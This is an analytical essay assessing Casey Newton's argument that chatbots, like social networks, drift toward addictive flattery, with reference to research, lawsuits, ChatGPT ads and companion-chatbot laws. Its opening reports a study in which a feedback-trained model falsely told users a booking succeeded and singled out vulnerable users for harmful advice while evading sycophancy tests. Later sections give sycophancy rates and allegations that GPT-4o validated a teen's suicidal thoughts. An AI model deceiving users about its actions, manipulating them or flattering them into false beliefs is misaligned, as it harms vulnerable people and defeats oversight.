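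*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a small model trained on thumbs ratings from simulated users. The model learned to say that it had booked a ticket when the booking had failed. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice, it learned to identify them, give them that advice, and behave normally with everyone else. Standard sycophancy tests often missed the change, and extra safety training helped only partly. The researchers chose situations where they expected problems, so the experiment shows that this behavior can occur but not how often it does.

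Other results are more reassuring. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, trained models to be more sycophantic and found that measures of lying and other misaligned behavior rose by less than five percentage points. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) cites research finding that sycophancy and truthfulness correspond to independent patterns in a model's activity. If so, developers might be able to reduce sycophancy without making models less truthful.

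A single fix may not work in every model, though. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, built detectors for sycophancy about facts and tested them on sycophancy about opinions. The detectors still worked well in one of Google's Gemma models but did little better than chance in one of Meta's Llama models.

Newton's claim is therefore strongest for training that rewards immediate satisfaction above everything else. OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update describes a move in that direction, but nobody has shown that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings taught GPT-4o to hide what it internally represented as true.

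### What happened to GPT-4o

The rollback removed only one update to GPT-4o. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 4, 2025), OpenAI admitted that the model had sometimes failed to recognize "signs of delusion or emotional dependency", though it called such cases rare. Along with the break reminders, it promised that ChatGPT would soon help people think through major personal decisions instead of telling them what to do. It was also developing tools to detect distress and setting up an advisory group on mental health and youth development.

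Newton thought the changes were a start but almost certainly not enough. The break reminders don't change what ChatGPT says before the break.

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI later that month. Adam had first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it about suicide. His parents allege that GPT-4o validated his suicidal thoughts and drew him away from his family, and that OpenAI had designed it to foster dependence. OpenAI denied responsibility in its response that November, arguing that Adam had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

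Adam died on April 11, 2025, two weeks before the update that OpenAI withdrew, so the update can't have contributed to his death. If his parents' allegations are accurate, the earlier version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI went back to, was not safe for someone in his position either.

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. Users who had grown attached to the old model protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. The protests complicate Newton's hope that bad publicity would restrain flattery. Public anger had pushed OpenAI to make ChatGPT less ingratiating in April, but this time it led the company to bring back a model that people had come to depend on. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

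### Sycophancy in 2026

Newer models are still sycophantic. The *SPINE* study tested four commercial models on 100 questions that contained a false assumption and 100 that rested on a stereotype. The table gives the share of conversations in which each model ended up endorsing the false belief.

| Model | False facts, within 5 turns | False facts, within 25 turns | Stereotypes, within 5 turns | Stereotypes, within 25 turns |
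|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The figures for false facts include the 2% to 8% of questions on which the model didn't give the correct answer even at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 also served as the judge, which may have affected its score. Few people argue with a chatbot for 25 turns, so these rates are a poor guide to a typical conversation. They matter more for someone who returns to the same delusion for hours. Emotional appeals, which a distressed user is likely to make often, weakened a model's position in 44% of the turns that used them, compared with 20% for appeals to logic.

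Models show little sign of becoming less sycophantic. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it tested gave users more supporting than opposing considerations, with no significant trend since 2024. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reported that average sycophancy in Google's Gemini family rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in 3.0. OpenAI's model did best in the *SPINE* study, as one would hope if the company kept its promise to test for sycophancy before each launch, but it still gave in on about two-thirds of the false facts.

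## The argument from social media engagement

Newton sees flattery as one result of commercial pressure. His comparison with social networks, which he set out in two Platformer columns in March and April 2025, has five steps, mostly from the April column:

1. Companies pursue growth. Newton calls growing usage and revenue "the prime directive for most companies".
2. At social networks, that pursuit hurt some users. The algorithms that raised usage also created "feelings of addiction" and other harms of overuse, including depression.
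3. Chatbots learn more about a person than a feed can. They ask about people's lives and relationships, then use the answers in a way that "simulates a feeling of understanding".
4. People reward flattery and warmth. The better chatbots are at seeming to understand, "the more that people like them".
5. Competition favors quick gains. Restraint requires long-term thinking, but "the platforms are seeking short-term wins".

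He concluded that chatbots would become addictive in ways that make the last decade's debate about screen time "look minor in comparison". In the March column, he suggested that chatbot makers could avoid this by accepting partial responsibility for their users' mental health.

Few people would dispute that companies want to grow. The other steps are less secure.

### Did social networks harm their users?

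In the March column for Platformer, Newton treated this question as unresolved. He cited the US Surgeon General's 2023 advisory, which found that social networks can harm young people's mental health, alongside studies that found no measurable effect on the population's well-being. A month later, he stated the harm as a fact.

The two findings he cited are compatible. Suppose 5% of users lose one point on a ten-point scale of well-being and everyone else gains 0.05 points. The average barely changes, although one user in 20 is much worse off. Newton's argument depends only on such a minority existing, but studies of averages can't show that it does.

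Mike Masnick, who runs the tech policy blog Techdirt, thinks the evidence is much weaker than that. In *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta*, he writes that researchers have repeatedly looked for a causal link between social media and teenagers' mental health problems and never found one. Masnick is a committed opponent of these lawsuits, and a failure to establish a link doesn't prove that none exists. But if the science is this unsettled, Newton can't use social media as a proven precedent.

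Masnick was attacking verdicts from spring 2026. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young woman, known in court as KGM, who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She blamed the platforms for her depression, self-harm, body dysmorphic disorder and social phobia, while the companies blamed other traumas in her life. The jury had to decide whether the companies' negligence was "a substantial factor" in the harm, a lower bar than being the main cause. It awarded her $6 million. That same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case about child exploitation and misleading claims about safety.

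The Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the verdict in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Both companies appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026, and a later ABC News report).

The trials are better evidence of how companies behave than of how social media affects people, because a jury's view of one woman's history can't settle a scientific dispute about millions. Jurors saw internal documents in which employees raised safety concerns and discussed tradeoffs. In *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures*, Newton (2026) describes similar testimony from George Volichenko, a data scientist who had worked on Instagram's team for teenagers' mental well-being. He told a federal court that the team had little freedom to launch features that would really help. This supports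 Newton's claim that the pursuit of growth crowds out safety work, even if the size of the resulting harm remains unknown.

### What a chatbot knows

Newton wrote in April 2025 that Instagram and TikTok have only "limited signals" about what a person might want to see. A year later, arguing for limits on social networks, he described the same platforms as sophisticated systems that analyze people's behavior to find what will keep them there longest. Both descriptions are partly right. A feed records what people do, including things they would never admit to, such as lingering over an ex's vacation photos, but it misses what they might choose to tell a chatbot, such as why the breakup still hurts.

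Nobody has shown that information people confide holds their attention better than information gathered by observing their behavior. Confided information does make a different kind of product possible, because a chatbot can write a reply for one person, while a feed can only select from what other people have posted. It could also help a chatbot notice that someone needs a doctor. Newton's third step therefore describes an ability, and its danger depends on what the company trains the chatbot to do with it.

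### Approval, engagement and revenue

Newton moves quickly between user approval, engagement and revenue, which companies can measure separately. User approval is how highly people rate an answer when they get it, for example with a thumbs-up. Engagement is how often and how long they use a product, and revenue is what the company earns from them. A chatbot that answers a tax question correctly in one reply may win approval but end the visit. Someone scrolling through a feed at 2 a.m. may be highly engaged but wish they could stop.

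The evidence that people like flattery is mostly about approval. Studies of preference data don't record whether people came back the next day. The link between flattery and approval is also uncertain, since the most sycophantic chatbots in the Duke experiment earned no higher ratings than the ordinary one.

Training for the April 2025 update to GPT-4o also rewarded the model for winning users' approval, as measured by thumbs ratings. Newton noted that the flattery brought ChatGPT thousands of five-star reviews. But OpenAI quickly rolled the update back, which a company trying to raise usage above all else would be unlikely to do, so the episode is better described as a training error than as a plan to hook users.

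That only partly clears OpenAI, because training can produce flattery without anyone planning it, and Newton's argument doesn't require a plan. OpenAI's decision that August to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers is better evidence for his argument, though outsiders can't tell whether the company wanted to keep their subscriptions or was simply respecting their choice.

Newton faced a similar problem when he doubted Meta's distinction between making its AI app enjoyable and driving engagement. The distinction is real, but it shows only when the two goals conflict. If Meta found that shorter answers left people happier but sent them away sooner, whether it then shortened its answers would show which goal mattered more, which a system prompt can't show.

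### Three ways to make money

How strongly a company wants people to keep using its product depends on how it earns money. The table compares three simplified cases.

| Product | What an extra hour of use brings the company | What the company has most reason to seek |
|---|---|---|
| Feed funded by ads | More ads to sell, at little extra cost | Time |
| Companion app with paid extras | Computing costs, and a chance to sell extras | Attachment |
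| General assistant on a flat subscription | Computing costs, and no extra fee | Renewal |

Newton's argument fits the feed best, since almost every extra minute is worth something to the company.

The argument applies differently to companion apps. Long hours of use don't bring in enough money on their own, as Character.AI's bankruptcy suggests. The money comes from people who care enough about a character to buy it a longer memory or a new outfit. A companion app could therefore profit from someone who visits for ten minutes every night and can't bear to cancel, and limits on screen time wouldn't affect that person.

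The argument is weakest for companies that charge a flat subscription, although heavy use can still be profitable if it makes people stay longer. As an invented example, suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and each hour of use costs the company 20 cents. Someone who chats for 20 hours a month leaves the company $16, or $160 over ten months. At 40 hours, the monthly margin falls to $12, and the customer has to stay for more than 13 months before the company earns more than $160. Such a company should therefore want its customers to find the product indispensable without using it all day.

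This assumes that the company acts in its own financial interest. Newton quotes Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, calling the algorithms of YouTube, TikTok and Netflix "myopic and greedy far beyond what maximizes shareholder value". If he is right, a company might chase usage even when doing so loses money, perhaps because managers judge their teams by usage. Newton's argument would then extend to flat subscriptions. But the quote is one observer's impression of entertainment services, and Newton offers no evidence that a chatbot maker has behaved this way.

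### Ads come to ChatGPT

ChatGPT no longer fits the flat-subscription case as well as it did when Newton wrote. In October 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience at Harvard that he hated ads and regarded them as a "last resort", according to Tubefilter's *OpenAI’s CEO said ads were a “last resort” business model* (2026). He said ads set users' incentives against the company's, which is close to Newton's own complaint.

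OpenAI announced in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that it would test ads on its free tier and its $8-a-month Go plan, and keep its more expensive plans free of ads. The tests began that February. Advertisers can pay per view or per click, and the system chooses ads based partly on the current conversation, as OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains. More conversations therefore give OpenAI more chances to earn money. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*.

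ChatGPT's ad business grew quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported annualized ad revenue of $1 billion in August. By late October, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The company's finance chief said in December that the annualized rate had risen from $2 billion before the holidays to $3 billion after Cyber Monday. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) cautions that the higher figure may be a seasonal peak.

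Even that peak, sustained for a year, would bring in less than a tenth of the $35 billion OpenAI expects to take in during 2026. The rate before the holidays comes to less than $2 a year per weekly user. The figure is higher for those who see ads, since some users never do. Still, an American who upgrades to Go pays $96 a year. For now, OpenAI has far more to gain from persuading free users to subscribe than from keeping them talking.

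OpenAI also promises not to optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, not to let ads influence answers, not to show ads to users it believes are under 18, and not to place ads near sensitive topics such as mental health. Its *Ad policies* list grief, loneliness and relationship distress as forms of personal vulnerability. If OpenAI keeps these promises, the conversations that worry Newton most should earn it no ad money directly, but a lonely person who returns every night will also ask about things like recipes and shoes, where OpenAI can show ads. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, asks how users could trust answers from a model trained to bring in ad revenue. There is no public evidence that OpenAI trains ChatGPT that way, but outsiders can't easily check.

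So ads strengthen Newton's argument about general assistants, because they give OpenAI a reason to want more use from people who previously cost it money. That reason will get stronger if each user becomes more valuable to advertisers.

### Laws on companion chatbots

Newton predicted in March 2025 that states would eventually adapt many of their laws on young people and social networks to cover AI. That October, California passed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots. It requires operators to have a protocol for conversations about suicide and to tell users they are talking to software if they might otherwise be misled. When an operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

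The break reminder comes straight from social media, and Newton had suggested something like it. The suicide protocol and the disclosure deal with problems that a feed doesn't have. An earlier provision against rewarding users at unpredictable intervals would have addressed engagement more directly, but legislators dropped it.

Rijo (2026), in *Explaining companion chatbot*, separates companions from general assistants by purpose. California instead defines a companion by what a system can do, including whether it can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. That definition could cover ChatGPT, which fits the evidence that some people use general assistants for company.

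State legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. Ambrose's count confirms Newton's prediction, but Ambrose objects to the result. Ambrose argues that many of the bills reuse age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans, which didn't work for social media, and that differing state rules would burden companies without protecting children. Ambrose prefers parental controls, transparency and safeguards aimed at documented harms.

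The research on Character.AI users gives some support to targeted safeguards, because it found that people's reasons for using the app mattered more than how long they spent on it. Experience with social media suggests that optional tools do little. Volichenko's testimony was about an opt-in Instagram prompt to take a ten-minute break, and according to the headline of a Bloomberg story Newton linked to, 99% of teens shunned an early safety tool. California's reminder is at least on by default.

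Chatbot laws adapted from social media laws may also be vulnerable to First Amendment challenges. Newton noted that courts had blocked most of the social media laws on those grounds, and the judge in *Garcia* left open whether a chatbot's output is speech.

### Regulating design without regulating speech

After the two verdicts, Newton tried to find a way around that obstacle in Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?* Section 230 is the 1996 US law that generally protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. The plaintiffs avoided it by suing over features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and constant notifications. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *What jury verdicts against Meta and YouTube mean for tech companies accountability*, Judge Carolyn Kuhl had ruled before the Los Angeles trial that a company could be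 liable for harm from infinite scroll itself, even if scrolling led users to harmful posts.

Masnick considers the distinction between design and content an illusion. He asks readers to imagine Instagram with all its usual features but only videos of paint drying. He argues that nobody would become addicted, so the content must cause the harm. Eric Goldman, the law professor who commented on *Garcia*, likewise regards a platform's layout as an editorial decision about other people's speech.

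Newton reversed the experiment by imagining an Instagram full of posts about self-harm and eating disorders, but without autoplay or notifications, where users had to press a button to see each new post. He thought it obvious that fewer people would be harmed. This is also only a thought experiment, but it answers Masnick's. The paint videos show that design can't do the damage alone, which leaves open whether design makes harmful content more dangerous. Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed* quotes Gregory Dickinson, a law professor, who says that case law does separate a book's contents from how it is printed, though the boundary remains unsettled.

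Newton accepts part of the critics' case. He opposes New Mexico's treatment of encrypted messaging as a defect, and he thinks limits on recommending legal content would violate the First Amendment. He would start with mechanical features, such as autoplay or notifications sent to teenagers after midnight.

He has less of an answer to Masnick's point about cost. One trial lasted six weeks and the other nearly seven, and TikTok and Snap settled the Los Angeles case before it began. A small forum couldn't afford to defend its notification settings before a jury. A statute that named the forbidden features would be easier on small sites than letting each jury decide what counts as defective.

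Masnick also warns that companies will stop investigating their own risks if plaintiffs can use the findings against them. Newton welcomes liability, but it could discourage the openness he also wants from companies. He praised OpenAI for publishing its research on loneliness and complained that Meta had done far less such work since a whistleblower, Frances Haugen, exposed its internal findings.

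The column is about social networks, and its solution only partly applies to chatbots. Lawmakers could restrict a companion app's late-night notifications without changing what the chatbot says, but a rule against flattery would change the replies themselves. A rule about training, such as a ban on rewarding models for longer conversations, might come closer to Newton's distinction. Courts would still have to decide whether such a rule regulates a product's design or its speech.

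### Between panic and hype

Newton's later description of his general outlook is more cautious than his forecast about addiction. In *Introducing Machine Gods*, Newton and Roose (2026) call their approach "AI realism" and place it between skeptics who think language models are fundamentally flawed and accelerationists who want the technology to spread as fast as possible. They promise "considered uncertainty" and say nothing about AI's future is inevitable. They take warnings of catastrophe seriously but argue that journalism that makes room only for panic leaves people feeling powerless.

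The essay mentions chatbots only briefly, when it lists the public's anxieties, as products that "may prove harmful" to children. That wording fits the evidence better than Newton's April 2025 prediction, although he has not withdrawn it.
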